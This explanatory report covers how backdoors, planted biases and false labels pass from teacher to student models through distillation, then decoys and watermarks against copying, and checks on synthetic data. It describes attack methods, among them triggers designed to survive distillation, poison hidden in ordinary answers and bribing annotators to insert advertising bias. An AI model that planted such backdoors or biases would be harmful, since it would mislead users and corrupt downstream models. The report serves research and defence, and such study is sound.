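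Backdoors that depend on a rare trigger also mostly fail to pass from teacher to student when the distillation prompts are clean. In *Pay Attention to the Triggers*, De Muri, Vero and colleagues (2025) tested six backdoored teachers, which gave harmful answers in 10 to 93 percent of tests with the trigger. After distillation on a popular set of clean prompts, the students gave harmful answers in at most 5.7 percent of those tests. Attackers choose rare triggers so that nobody sets them off by accident, but this also keeps the triggers out of the student's training data.

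An attacker who expects distillation can design a backdoor that is more likely to survive it. De Muri and colleagues designed triggers that ordinary prompts partly resemble, and the backdoor worked in up to about 60 percent of tests on students. These students learned from the teacher's probabilities instead of its finished text, which seems to be essential for the backdoor to transfer. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues, 2026) used a trigger of this kind to make two teachers refuse requests, and compared students that learned in different ways from the same general prompts.

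| Teacher | Student | Teacher refuses after trigger | Student trained on text | Student trained on probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-1.7B | 99% | 3% | 69% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-0.6B | 99% | 0% | 19% |
| Gemma-4B | Gemma-4B | 100% | 1.5% | 85.5% |
| Gemma-4B | Gemma-2B | 100% | 0% | 56.5% |

A prompt that partly resembles the trigger may make the teacher slightly more likely to refuse without making it refuse. The text then looks normal, but the probabilities contain a trace of the backdoor. Companies that distil a rival's model usually train on its text alone, so they run less risk of inheriting this kind of backdoor than developers who distil a downloaded model and can train on its probabilities.

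The same study trained teachers on exam questions, and that knowledge did pass to students through text. On GPQA, a difficult science test, the four students' average score rose from 26.3 to 31.1 percent after they trained on a teacher's answers to general prompts. Exam training changes a teacher's answers to many prompts, while a backdoor changes only the answers that follow the trigger. Mansurov and colleagues also reported gains from number lists alone, but the evidence is mixed. In the one student they checked, lists from a teacher without exam training produced more than half of the GPQA gain. The result on ARC, an easier science test, is more convincing, as that student scored 56.3 percent with the exam-trained teacher's lists and 47.4 percent with the other teacher's.

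### When the behaviour fades and when it grows

Let p be the share of a teacher's training examples that carry the behaviour, and q the share of its outputs that do. If a student trains only on those outputs, its p equals the teacher's q. The behaviour therefore becomes rarer in the training data from teacher to student when q < p, and more common when q > p.

Suppose a teacher and a student each train on 100,000 examples, and 2,000 of the teacher's are poisoned, so p is 2 percent. If 0.24 percent of the developer's prompts concern the poisoned topic, and the teacher shows the behaviour on all of them, the student gets 240 poisoned examples. If the teacher has instead learned to insert the planted content into 60 percent of all its answers, the student gets 60,000.

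It would be a mistake to apply the same ratio again in every generation. In the growing case, another thirty-fold increase would make the share 1,800 percent. The fading case is more interesting, because q is really the product of two numbers:

q = a × s,

where a is the share of prompts that call up the behaviour and s is how often the model shows it when they do. As Souly and colleagues found, the number of poisoned examples can matter more than their share. If 240 examples are enough to teach the student the behaviour fully, s stays at 1 and the share stays at 0.24 percent in every later generation. The behaviour has become rarer in the data without becoming any weaker in the models. If the prompts never contain the trigger, however, a is zero and the behaviour is gone from the data after one step.

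Developers also filter synthetic data and mix it with human writing. If a tenth of the student's data comes from the teacher and the rest is clean, the share of the student's data that shows the behaviour is 0.1 × q, so the behaviour grows only when q is more than ten times p. The example also leaves out whatever passes through the teacher's probabilities and counts only visible instances of the behaviour, so it doesn't cover subliminal learning or the kind of transfer that Draganov and colleagues found.

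### Poison that spreads through ordinary answers

To make q large, an attacker needs the teacher to show the behaviour in response to ordinary prompts. Liang and colleagues tried this by placing the planted content inside normal answers to unrelated questions, instead of in separate examples. They still poisoned 2 percent of the training data. The table gives infection rates for ordinary poisoned answers, the most infectious new version, and a version with text added to make the planted sentence fit in.

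| Planted content | Ordinary poison | Placed inside normal answers | Placed inside and disguised |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hostile opinion of Donald Trump | 0.20% | 85.6% | 23.0% |
| A false value for the mathematical constant e | 0.22% | 62.4% | 14.5% |
| Praise of OpenAI as the best technology company | 0.06% | 87.8% | 58.0% |

Even the lowest rate in the last column is seven times the original 2 percent. The method also worked with five existing kinds of backdoor, raising their infection rates from below 0.5 percent to between 22 and 67 percent. The student models then showed the planted behaviour about as often as their teachers did.

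The researchers repeated the process for five generations, training each model on the previous one's outputs. They measured how often the attack succeeded in each model, not the infection rate of each new dataset. The success rate fell sharply after the first model with ordinary poison, but stayed stable or rose with the new method.

The infection rates are probably less alarming than they look. They count any answer that contains the planted sentence, including some that contradict it. One infected answer gave e as 3.14 and immediately added that this is really the value of π. Many infected answers are absurd. In one, a letter to an estate agent about houses with large gardens mentions that people believe Donald Trump is a bad person. A developer who read twenty answers from a dataset with an infection rate of 60 percent would expect to find about twelve infected ones. The disguised version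 is harder to spot but spreads less.

### Students with a stronger bias than their teacher

A bias that fits naturally into the answer is much harder to notice. In *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models* (2025), Chaudhari, Hayes and colleagues trained a teacher model on 10,000 examples, a few of which inserted an advertisement for Gibble, an invented shop, into an otherwise useful answer. The poisoned examples contained no trigger. One version used 50 of them across a range of tasks, and another used 25 from a single task, summarising product reviews.

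| Poisoned examples | Tested on | Teacher advertises | Student advertises |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50, various tasks | tasks in the student's training | 69.2% | 73.6% |
| 50, various tasks | tasks new to both models | 5.6% | 33.4% |
| 25, review summaries | review summaries | 69.4% | 76.9% |
| 25, review summaries | other tasks | 0% | 0% |

The large increase on new tasks is not surprising, because the student saw far more advertising in training than the teacher had. Fifty of the teacher's 10,000 training examples contained an advertisement, so p was 0.5 percent. If the teacher advertised as often in the student's training data as it did in tests, about 3,460 of the student's 5,000 examples contained an advertisement, so q was about 69 percent.

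The smaller increases on familiar tasks are within the variation between the three training runs. But the effect is probably real, because students also advertised more than their teachers in three other pairs of models, including two in which the teacher and student came from different companies. Other biases also increased. One teacher recommended meat dishes in 46.8 percent of its recipe summaries, and its student did so in 72.4 percent. The rate of insecure password code rose from 75.8 percent in the teacher to 88.5 percent in the student.

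The attacker needs to know something about how the student will be trained. The poisoned examples resembled prompts that the student's developer would later use, so the teacher was likely to advertise in the answers that the student would learn from. Chaudhari and colleagues argue that an attacker could get such examples into the teacher's data by bribing some of the contractors who write them. That seems plausible for a common task such as summarising reviews, but less so for unusual or private prompts.

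### Triggers in the student's own prompts

A triggered behaviour can also survive if the trigger gets into the prompts that the developer gives the teacher. In *Inherited or Learned?*, Sumit, Rahman and colleagues (2026) used teachers that refused requests containing a certain two-letter string, and put that string into 150 of 3,000 prompts (5 percent). They also tested six other two-letter strings to see whether the models had learned the trigger itself or reacted to anything odd.

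| Position of the trigger | Model family | Teacher: right string / wrong strings | Student: right string / wrong strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of the prompt | Qwen | 99.5% / 99.0% | 95.0% / 43.7% |
| End of the prompt | Llama | 100% / 70.6% | 96.9% / 5.8% |
| End of the prompt | Gemma | 99.7% / 13.1% | 97.4% / 16.9% |
| Random | Qwen | 96.3% / 51.4% | 16.1% / 18.6% |
| Random | Llama | 99.5% / 38.3% | 47.4% / 28.4% |
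| Random | Gemma | 99.9% / 14.1% | 79.2% / 25.5% |

A backdoor can change considerably when it passes from teacher to student. The Qwen teachers with the trigger at the end refused almost any request that ended in two stray letters, while their students were much better at distinguishing the real trigger from other letters. When the trigger's position was random, the Gemma students refused less often than their teachers in response to the real trigger, but more often in response to the wrong strings. A developer who tests only the original trigger would miss the changes in how students respond to other strings.

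The student may not have learned the backdoor from the teacher. Sumit and colleagues trained other students on the same prompts without a teacher, using human answers to the clean prompts and the fixed refusal for the 150 poisoned ones. With the trigger at the end, the Llama and Gemma students still refused in 87 to 93 percent of tests with the right string, so the poisoned examples alone were enough to plant the backdoor in them. Only the small Qwen student needed the teacher. It refused about 10 percent of the time without one and 62 percent of the time when it learned from the teacher's text.

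The Qwen result is odd because both versions of the student were trained on the same refusals and only the clean answers differed. The researchers suggest that a student learns text from a related model more easily than human writing, which leaves it more capacity to learn the few poisoned examples. They did not test this directly. If they are right, clean synthetic data could make a student more vulnerable to poisoned examples from another source.

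### Experiments and deployed models

Researchers planted all of these behaviours in models they trained for the purpose. None of the studies tracks a planted behaviour from one publicly used model to another. The clearest sign of transfer in a deployed model is DeepSeek V3 introducing itself as ChatGPT, and nobody seems to have planted that. The mutated ransomware on VirusTotal was a real case of contaminated data, but it isn't known to have affected a language model.

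Still, the conditions for an attack exist outside the laboratory. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could alter enough of Wikipedia to poison about 0.27 percent of a typical pretraining dataset, more than the 0.1 percent Hu and colleagues used. Companies also have a reason to plant decoys in their own models' answers for competitors who copy those answers.

The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that backdoors are not spreading, because a developer who doesn't know the trigger is unlikely to find a backdoor by chance. But ordinary synthetic data are least likely to pass on behaviour that depends on a secret trigger. A subtle bias without a trigger, such as favouring one company's products, seems the more realistic danger. It appears in ordinary answers, so it can pass to student models through text alone, and users may mistake it for impartial advice.

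## Decoys planted to expose or punish model copying

A company that suspects a rival of training on its model's answers can plant something false in those answers and look for it in the rival's model. Such a decoy may be harmless and serve only as evidence. Other decoys are meant to make the rival's model worse, whether or not anyone finds them.

### Invented words and streets

Publishers used decoys long before language models existed. The 1975 *New Columbia Encyclopedia* has a fictitious entry on Lillian Virginia Mountweazel, a fountain designer turned photographer who died in an explosion while working for Combustibles magazine. The languagehat blog post *esquivalience or releasing giant turtles* quotes one of the editors: "If someone copied Lillian, then we'd know they'd stolen from us." The *New Oxford American Dictionary* included an invented word, "esquivalience", which later turned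 up on Dictionary.com, according to Gruber (2005). Mapmakers also add nonexistent streets to catch copying.

An invented entry is strong evidence of copying because no independent research could have produced it, but it doesn't prove that the copying was illegal. Fred Worth, who wrote a trivia encyclopedia, made up the first name Philip for the television detective Columbo. When the name appeared in the game Trivial Pursuit, he sued and lost, because the makers had taken their facts from several sources and arranged them differently. In 1992 an American court decided that copyright does not protect invented streets on a map, reasoning that otherwise nobody could safely reuse the map's facts.

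Even a decoy meant only as evidence can mislead people. In 2008 Slovakia's state weather service suspected a commercial website of copying its data, so it changed the reported temperature for the mountain Chopok from 9.5 °C to 1 °C. The false reading soon appeared on the website, where people planning a walk could have relied on it.

### Google's trap for Bing

In 2010 Google noticed that Bing, Microsoft's search engine, was oddly good at handling rare misspellings. When someone searched for "torsoraphy", Google corrected the word to "tarsorrhaphy", a medical procedure, and listed the Wikipedia page about it. Bing listed the same page first without correcting the spelling. ITPro's *Microsoft and Google squabble over copy claims* reports that even results Google considered mistakes were appearing on Bing.

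Search Engine Land's *Google* describes the test that followed. Google invented about 100 searches that hardly anyone would type, such as "hiybbprqag", for which Google and Bing found nothing or a few poor matches. It then wrote code to put an unrelated page at the top of its own results for each search. From 17 December, about 20 Google engineers ran these searches at home in Microsoft's browser, with the Bing toolbar and the Suggested Sites feature switched on, and clicked on the planted results. By 31 December, some of the planted pages had begun to appear on Bing.

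Only seven to nine of the 100 searches produced the planted result on Bing, and Google didn't know why the others failed. But the pages had nothing to do with the search terms, so even one match would be hard to explain by chance. The success rate is a poor measure of how much Bing relied on Google in ordinary searches. It could overstate that reliance, because Bing had almost no other information about an invented word, or understate it, because only 20 people had clicked.

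Microsoft first called the test a "spy-novelesque stunt" that had produced extreme outliers, in a statement quoted in Time's *Search Engine Fight* (2011). Microsoft executive Yusuf Mehdi then wrote in Bing's *Setting the record straight*, "We do not copy results from any of our competitors." He said Bing used anonymous records of customers' clicks as one of more than a thousand inputs, and that Google had manipulated Bing by "click fraud".

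Google and Microsoft mostly disagreed about what counts as copying. A toolbar that reports which pages people visit can link a search term to the page they click on next, and it could do this on any website with a search box. Google could have checked whether Bing also used clicks from other sites by planting results on one. If those results had reached Bing too, Microsoft's description would have been fair, although Bing would still have been benefiting from Google's work. In *My thoughts on this week’s debate*, the Google engineer Cutts wrote that he did not believe Bing was purely piggybacking on Google, but that he was surprised by how strongly Microsoft had denied the claims.

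The test was unlikely to harm anyone. Google's code dropped a planted page if its search term became even mildly popular, and Google planned to remove the code afterwards. It also published what it had done, as Kaspersky had done a year earlier with its harmless test files.

### The fake tools in Claude Code

On 30 March 2026 Anthropic published a version of its coding agent, Claude Code, that accidentally exposed its source code. The code was more than 512,000 lines long, according to *Inside Claude Code*. The blogger alex000kim read it the next day and found a setting called "fake tools".

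An agent's model receives a list of tool definitions, each giving a tool's name, purpose and inputs. To use a tool, the model writes a call in a fixed format, and the program on the user's computer carries it out. When the fake tools setting is on, Claude Code asks Anthropic's server to add invented definitions to the list. alex000kim explains that this is meant to contaminate the data of anyone who records the traffic to train a competing model. That model might then call tools that do not exist, and an invented tool name in its output would be good evidence of copying.

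The setting applied only to the command-line version of Claude Code, and only if two switches were on. One was a remote switch that was "false" by default, according to an excerpt in LocoreMind's *Claude Code's Anti-Distillation System* (2026), though Anthropic could still have turned it on for some users. LocoreMind also says that the other switch, which Anthropic sets when it builds the program, was off in the public version. This is less certain than the remote switch's default because the evidence is a placeholder function.

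The leaked code contains the request but not the server's response, so it doesn't show what the invented tools looked like, whether Anthropic used them on customers, or whether they affected any competitor's model. LocoreMind writes that a student model trained on the data would call nonexistent tools, but nobody outside Anthropic seems to have tested this.

If the server adds the fake tool definitions, someone recording the traffic on their own computer may see only Claude's replies. A fake tool would then enter the training data only if Claude mentioned or called it. But if Claude called it, the user's program couldn't run it and would return an error, so an honest customer could encounter the decoy too. Anthropic may have had a subtler design in mind.

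Anthropic doesn't seem to have commented on the fake tools. Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* doesn't mention them, but quotes a spokesperson who blamed the leak on human error in packaging the release. Anthropic had come closest to an announcement five weeks earlier, when it said it was developing safeguards to make Claude's outputs less useful for illicit distillation "without degrading the experience for legitimate customers".

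### Marks that a student inherits

A watermark is a decoy that contains no false statement. The most common kind uses a secret key and the last few tokens to divide the vocabulary at random into "green" and "red" tokens, then makes the model slightly more likely to choose green ones. If the effect is weak, readers don't notice it, but someone with the key can count the green tokens and find more than chance would produce.

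*Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024) showed that a model fine-tuned on watermarked text acquires a detectable trace of the watermark, which the paper calls radioactivity. The trace is easier to detect when watermarked text makes up more of the training data. *Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking* (2025) puts watermarks into test questions to find out whether a model has trained on them.

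To look for it, the teacher's owner gives the suspected student n different pieces of text and measures g, the average probability that its next token is green. If the student never learned from watermarked text, g should be close to γ, the share of the vocabulary that is green. The chance of a result at least as high as g is then at most

p = exp(−2n(g − γ)²).

Suppose half the vocabulary is green and the owner uses 10,000 pieces of text. If the student gives green tokens a probability of 52 percent, p is exp(−8), or about 1 in 3,000. At 51 percent, p is about 14 percent, which is almost no evidence.

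A stronger watermark is easier to detect but makes the teacher's answers worse. Xu, Robey and colleagues (2026), in *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, reduced this cost by using a small stand-in for the unknown student. An ordinary watermark favours all green tokens equally, including ones that fit badly. Their fingerprint adjusts each token t in proportion to

qₜ × (1 − L) if t is green, and −qₜ × L if t is red,

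where qₜ is the probability that the stand-in gives to t and L is the total probability of all green tokens. It therefore mostly favours green tokens that were likely anyway. On school maths problems, with equal accuracy for the teacher, the fingerprint gave a p-value of 0.01 and the ordinary watermark 0.09.

A p-value of 0.01 is not enough for a public accusation, because a company that tested 50 innocent models at that threshold could have up to about a 40 percent chance (1 − 0.99⁵⁰) of accusing at least one. Some tests are also biased. *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025) warns that if the watermark is not applied token by token, an innocent model that writes like the teacher can appear to carry it.

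Even a genuine trace does not prove that the developer queried the teacher. The student may have picked up the teacher's text from the web, as DeepSeek V3 may have done with ChatGPT's output, or from a third model.

### Answers that make a student worse

Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025), in *Antidistillation Sampling*, designed a way for a teacher to write reasoning that damages a student trained on it. They also used a small stand-in for the student, with parameters θ. Let ℓ be a loss that is high when the stand-in does badly at a task such as maths. One training step of size η on a token x changes this loss by about

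η ∇ℓ · ∇log p(x).

Calculating this separately for every possible token would be far too slow. But the same product, without η, is the rate at which log p(x) rises when the stand-in's parameters move in the direction ∇ℓ, which makes it worse at the task. The researchers therefore make one slightly damaged copy of the stand-in and compare the two:

Δ(x) = [log p(x; θ + ε∇ℓ) − log p(x; θ)] / ε,

where ε is a small number. Tokens that the damaged copy finds more likely are the ones that do most harm in training. The teacher then chooses each token with a probability proportional to

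exp(log p_teacher(x)/τ + λΔ(x)),

where τ controls how random its choices are and λ sets the strength of the poison. Suppose that τ is 1 and the teacher gives two tokens probabilities of 60 and 40 percent. If λΔ is 0 for the first and 0.5 for the second, the probabilities become about 48 and 52 percent.

With this method, a teacher could still answer 70 percent of questions correctly while its students did worse than if they had not trained on its answers. Making the teacher's choices more random harmed students this much only when it also cut the teacher's accuracy to 20 percent. The defender's stand-in for the student was a Qwen model and the actual student was a Llama model, so the defender doesn't need to know which model a copier will train.

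However, accuracy is a poor measure of the quality of the answers users receive. At a setting that left the teacher about 71 percent accurate, one answer to a simple problem about a painter's sales began with the word "fiber" repeated several times, apologised for being unable to help with painting charges, and then solved the problem correctly. The researchers counted only the final answer. At a weaker setting, the same teacher was 82 percent accurate. Fingerprints can also reduce accuracy. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, this teacher scored only 52 percent on school maths problems with a strong fingerprint, although the settings may have differed in other ways.

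*Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) makes the same criticism, arguing that a defence must also keep the reasoning fluent and usable. Other defences rewrite the teacher model's reasoning after it is finished. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) reports that this lowered student models' accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, to 10 percent, close to random guessing. Replacing only 30 tokens in each piece of reasoning had little effect.

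These results may not last. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, found that the harm from antidistillation sampling largely disappeared after further training, unless the poisoning was strong enough to ruin the teacher too. The three strengths they tried cut the teacher's performance by 10, 30 and 86 percent, and they thought even a 10 percent loss would probably be too much for a commercial product.

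A well-funded laboratory is likely to do further training anyway, but a student or hobbyist who fine-tunes a small model on published answers may not be able to afford it. The poison a company plants could therefore do the most lasting damage to students and hobbyists, whose copying matters least to the company.

### Who a decoy harms

The best argument for decoys is that evidence of distillation is otherwise hard to check. Anthropic's accusations against Chinese companies depend on account records that it has not published. If a rival's model contained a decoy, outsiders could test for it once the company that planted it revealed what to look for. Decoys may also deter copying by forcing a copier to check its data.

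Decoys deter copying only if copiers know that decoys may be present. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) instead makes its alterations harder to detect by changing only a few influential parts of the reasoning. The text stays more coherent for honest users, but they also have a harder time noticing that the reasoning is unreliable. Researchers who study how models reason could draw false conclusions from it.

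Xu and colleagues suggest fingerprinting only requests that look like an attempt to copy the model. This would spare most customers, but honest users could easily outnumber copiers among the flagged accounts. Suppose one account in 1,000 belongs to a copier, and the detector flags 90 percent of copiers and 1 percent of everyone else. Out of a million accounts, it flags 900 copiers and 9,990 honest customers. Anthropic found a reseller network that mixed distillation traffic with unrelated customers' requests, so a decoy aimed at one of the network's accounts could also reach those customers.

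People who later use the copied model have even less protection. They may not know it is a copy, and an error that looks like a small setback for a competitor could break a program they depend on. If the copy is then used to train other models, the fault may spread to the models of developers who never copied anything.

Every decoy has to be secret in some way, so secrecy alone doesn't make one unacceptable. The fictitious Mountweazel entry would have been useless if the encyclopedia had marked it as false. But a company can announce that its outputs contain decoys without identifying them, as some publishers have done. One atlas of Athens, for example, warned copiers that it included invented streets.

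The purpose of the decoy makes a bigger difference. The owner of a harmless mark only needs to find it in the copy, which need not hurt anyone, whereas a damaging decoy works only if the copied model fails, and that failure will often harm someone using the model in good faith. This seems to be a difference in kind. Disclosure doesn't remove it, although a warning at least lets people avoid the product. The sabotage that former employees accused Kaspersky of would clearly be wrong by this standard, since it would have worked by disabling programs that people needed.

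The danger of Claude Code's fake tools is harder to judge. A call to a nonexistent tool usually produces a visible error, which is less dangerous than a wrong answer that looks right, but an agent that fails halfway through a task can still cause trouble. If the aim is evidence, a watermark or an obscure invented fact would be safer. The company could deposit the watermark's key or the invented fact with an independent organisation before any copying takes place, so that a rival couldn't later accuse the company of fabricating the evidence.

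## Checks that stop a false label from spreading

Decoys can expose copying, but they don't correct the mistakes that copiers pass on. Vendors and developers can catch a false label before it leaves its source, when somebody is about to adopt it, or after it has spread. Early checks usually take the least work, since one correction at the source can make many later ones unnecessary.

### Lists of known clean files

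Antivirus vendors keep collections of harmless programs and can test a new signature on them before releasing it. No vendor has every clean file, so in February 2015 VirusTotal asked large software developers for the files in their catalogues and marked those files in its reports. If an engine flagged a marked file, VirusTotal told the engine's vendor. It also left the detection out of the report's total and tagged the file before forwarding it to other vendors, so that they could ignore the false verdict and not spread it in a "snowball effect".

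In its first week, with files from Microsoft alone, the project led vendors to fix more than 6,000 false positives. VirusTotal didn't say how many of these the vendors would have found anyway. But the tag is a good idea because laboratories receive the correction along with the file. When VirusTotal forwarded Panda's test file in 2010, it had no such tag with which to warn the next laboratory.

The main weakness is incomplete coverage. VirusTotal invited only very large developers, so the small company with the bookkeeping installer would not have qualified. A list of hashes also misses every new version of a program until the developer adds it. Kaspersky's false positives on Steam and QQ began with new versions of those programs.

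### Analysing the file before adopting a verdict

A vendor's own analysis can stop a false label that a clean-file list has missed. It takes far more work than looking up a hash, and it requires the file itself, which vendors often don't share.

Galloway, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Actively Understanding the Dynamics and Risks of the Threat Intelligence Ecosystem*, traced what security vendors pass on. They wrote harmless programs that imitated a keylogger, malware that records what people type, and submitted them to 30 vendors. Each time a program ran, it contacted a unique web address that encoded which copy the researchers had submitted and where it had run before. The researchers used requests for these addresses to track how the programs and addresses had spread.

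About two thirds of the vendors ran the programs, but only 17 percent shared what they had extracted. Web addresses were shared much more widely than the programs. In some cases, lookups of an address were 20 times as common as runs of the program. Once vendors had shared an address, somebody almost always blocked it or had it taken down, although the programs were harmless. A vendor that receives only an address or a hash has to trust the sender or find the file elsewhere. Sharing the files as well would let more vendors check each other's conclusions.

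### VirusTotal's rules of 2016

In May 2016, VirusTotal required companies that received others' results to contribute an engine, and it began to demand a certification or independent reviews for new engines. The tests had to follow the practices of AMTSO, a standards organisation for antivirus testing. VirusTotal also set up an address for reporting abuse and said it would cut off companies that didn't comply.

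The change caused a bitter dispute between established vendors and newer "next-gen" companies, according to SecurityWeek's *VirusTotal Policy Change Rocks Anti-Malware Industry*. Some of the newer companies eventually agreed to work with VirusTotal under protest, Harley (2017) writes in *The (testing) world turned upside down*. One of the newer companies, CrowdStrike, submitted to testing by SE Labs that July and detected all the malware without a false positive, SecurityWeek reported. SE Labs also did the review when VirusTotal added an engine from Cybereason, another newer company (VirusTotal, 2017).

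Companies therefore changed their behaviour, but this is not evidence that fewer false labels spread. Copying can even raise a scanner's score in an accuracy test if the test files come from VirusTotal. AMTSO's *Recommendations when including detection technologies in multi-scanner services* (2016) addressed this under the heading "No free ride", asking testers to attest that they had not based a certification test on the scanning service's own samples. This is sensible because a copier has no verdicts to copy for files that nobody has uploaded.

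The requirement to contribute an engine mainly stops companies from taking results without giving any back. It would not have stopped the name Bredolab from spreading, since the vendors that flagged Panda's file already had engines on VirusTotal. The rule against copying signatures without scrutiny would have stopped it if everyone had obeyed, but VirusTotal can't see how a laboratory reaches its verdicts. Outsiders could look for evidence of copying by planting files, as Kaspersky did for its demonstration to journalists. But VirusTotal's *Historic Terms of Service*, an earlier version of its conditions, prohibited using the site to "discredit, or bait any actor in the anti-malware space". Read strictly, that would prohibit planting files, which is the best test for copying.

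Eugene Kaspersky called the 2016 rules right but overdue, and warned that "parasites" could still get around them. He wanted VirusTotal to make automated, anonymous queries of its public site as difficult as possible, which would close an obvious loophole. He also wanted contributors to decide who could see their engines' results, but that would let established vendors shut out new competitors, including honest ones. Neither proposal would stop a contributor in good standing from copying a mistake.

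VirusTotal (2025) reaffirmed the 2016 policy when it introduced new access plans, which leave out security vendors that contribute no detections.

Willems, who tested Ultra AV, proposed disclosure instead. He suggested in his interview with Acohido that every security product should come with a list of what its maker built and what it took from shared sources, like the component lists that some software makers publish. He also wanted testing laboratories to repeat his upload test on other products. Those tests could expose vendors that left a borrowed source off their lists. The lists could also help people who count votes, since they can now treat related engines as one only if the relationship is public. A list would be most useful if it covered individual detections, but vendors would then have to record where each one came from.

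### Checking a teacher's answers

Developers who train a student on synthetic data can check the teacher's answers against something outside the teacher, such as an answer key, a test of whether a program runs, a formal proof, a measurement or a person's judgement. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024) tested how much this helps in *Beyond Model Collapse*. They trained a small model on 200,000 examples of a matrix calculation and used it to label up to 10 million new ones. A new model trained on 10 million unchecked labels did worse than the model that had produced them. Keeping only labels within 1 percent of the true answer nearly doubled accuracy.

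The teacher could not have done this filtering itself. When it produced 50 candidate answers to each problem, at least one was right for 60.4 percent of the problems, but the one it ranked most likely was right for only 19.2 percent.

A checker can be useful without being perfect. Suppose the teacher gets a share p of the labels wrong, and the checker keeps a share φ of the right labels and a share ψ of the wrong ones. Right labels outnumber wrong ones in the remaining data if

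(1 − p)φ > pψ, which is the same as p < 1 / (1 + ψ/φ).

In Feng and colleagues' simplified theory, with two possible labels and unlimited data, a student becomes perfectly accurate if the teacher's error rate is below this threshold and always wrong if it is above. If a checker keeps 90 percent of right labels and 30 percent of wrong ones, the threshold is 0.75, so the student can become perfectly accurate even when the teacher is wrong almost three quarters of the time. But the theory assumes that the checker's mistakes are unrelated to the content of the example. If a checker always accepts the same wrong answer to one kind of question, the student will learn that answer even if nearly all the other labels are right.

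Real checkers make quite different mistakes. The table gives examples from Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies.

| Check | Typical problem | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules that compare an answer with a key | Rejects right answers in an unexpected format | Rejected 10.4% of right answers to a set of maths problems and accepted no wrong ones |
| Tests run on a program | Miss faults that the tests don't cover | In 28.5% of sampled programming tasks, an attacker found a fix known to be wrong that passed |
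| Formal proof | Proves a statement that doesn't match the question | 84.5% of the answers accepted by a system that translated them into formal statements were right |
| A language model as judge | Accepts wrong answers | Accepted 33.6% of wrong answers to the maths problems and rejected 16.2% of right ones |

If a teacher is right 80 percent of the time, filtering its answers with this judge would reduce the share of wrong answers from 20 percent to about 9 percent. The fixed rules would remove all the wrong answers and also a tenth of the right ones, but they require an answer key, which a developer rarely has for new questions.

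Filtering can also distort the data by disproportionately discarding difficult examples. Gupta and Joshi report that one checker without an answer key rejected 49.0 percent of right answers to the hardest quarter of problems, but only 0.6 percent of those to the easiest quarter. A student model trained on the remaining answers would see fewer hard problems, so a filter meant to prevent model collapse could cause some of the same loss of rare material.

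In a second experiment, Feng and colleagues had a model summarise news articles and kept the one-eighth of its summaries that best matched professionally written ones. A student model trained on these did better than one trained on the full set of professional summaries. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) cites this and a later study by Amin and colleagues as evidence that checked synthetic data can beat human data. But the filter needed a professional summary of every article, so the experiment shows that a very good checker helps, not how to get one without so much human work.

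Using a better model as the checker did not solve this. Feng and colleagues also selected summaries with Llama 3, which wrote better summaries than the Llama 2 teacher, but the result was about as good as choosing at random. Llama 3 picked the summaries to which it assigned the highest probability, without checking them against the article.

### When the checker shares the teacher's mistakes

A model is a particularly poor judge of its own errors. *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) had six models answer questions about medical images and then judge whether their answers were right. On average, the models accepted 71.0 percent of their own wrong answers. Every model then judged the wrong answers of all six without being told which model had written them. Each was more likely to accept its own wrong answers than the others', even after adjusting for some models being more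 lenient and some errors being easier to miss.

A model's odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.32 to 8.53 times as high when the answer was its own. At those ratios, a judge that accepts half of other models' wrong answers would accept 70 to 90 percent of its own.

Asking the model to solve the problem again without seeing its first answer didn't help much, because it repeated the same or a compatible error in 79.0 percent of cases. When the researchers used the verdicts as feedback over five rounds, at least two thirds of the answers that began wrong stayed wrong and were accepted, while at most 5.9 percent became right. A more specific check worked better. The model first identified a visible detail that would distinguish its answer from an alternative, then looked for that detail without knowing which answer it had given. This reduced false acceptance by 14.6 percentage points compared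 with the best method that only hid the original answer.

Using a checker from a different model family also helps. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) compared 37 models on nine sets of problems and measured how much more often a model's answers were right after a checker had filtered them. The gain was largest when the checker came from another family and smallest when a model checked itself. Recent reasoning models gained almost nothing from checking themselves, perhaps because they already check their work while answering. One family showed signs of such checking in 96 percent of its answers.

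Even a checker from another family may struggle as teachers improve. *Variation in Verification* (2025) found that weaker models' errors are easy to spot because these models often contradict themselves, which stronger models do less. In a study that Gupta and Joshi describe, the share of wrong answers a checker caught fell from 68 to 17 percent as the models it was checking got stronger. Gupta and Joshi also report that nine leading models were worth only about two independent votes, so adding more judges may not make up for the missed errors.

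*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) recommends testing a checker on the errors its own teacher makes. A checker can do very well on random mistakes and still miss those errors.

A checker's bias becomes more important when models train on filtered data again and again. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, proved for linear regression that repeated filtering moves a model towards whatever the checker believes, provided that the amount of accepted data keeps growing. Suppose the true value of some quantity is 10, the checker believes it is 10.5, and the model starts at 8. If each round closes a fifth of the remaining distance to the checker's value, the model's estimate after k rounds is

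10.5 − 2.5 × 0.8ᵏ.

After seven rounds the estimate is 9.98, almost exactly right. After 20 rounds it is 10.47, and it keeps rising towards 10.5. A developer who stopped measuring after seven rounds would think the filter worked perfectly. In Yi and colleagues' theory, a stricter checker only makes the model reach the same wrong value sooner.

In their experiment with handwritten digits, filtering also helped a model that began with 500 real images improve greatly over 40 rounds of training, while a model without a filter got much worse. On a measure of image quality where lower is better, the filtered model reached 21.17, compared with 17.56 for a model trained on all 60,000 real images. But the best checker had trained on those 60,000 images, so its filtering passed on some of what it had learned from them. With weaker checkers, the improvement soon stopped or reversed.

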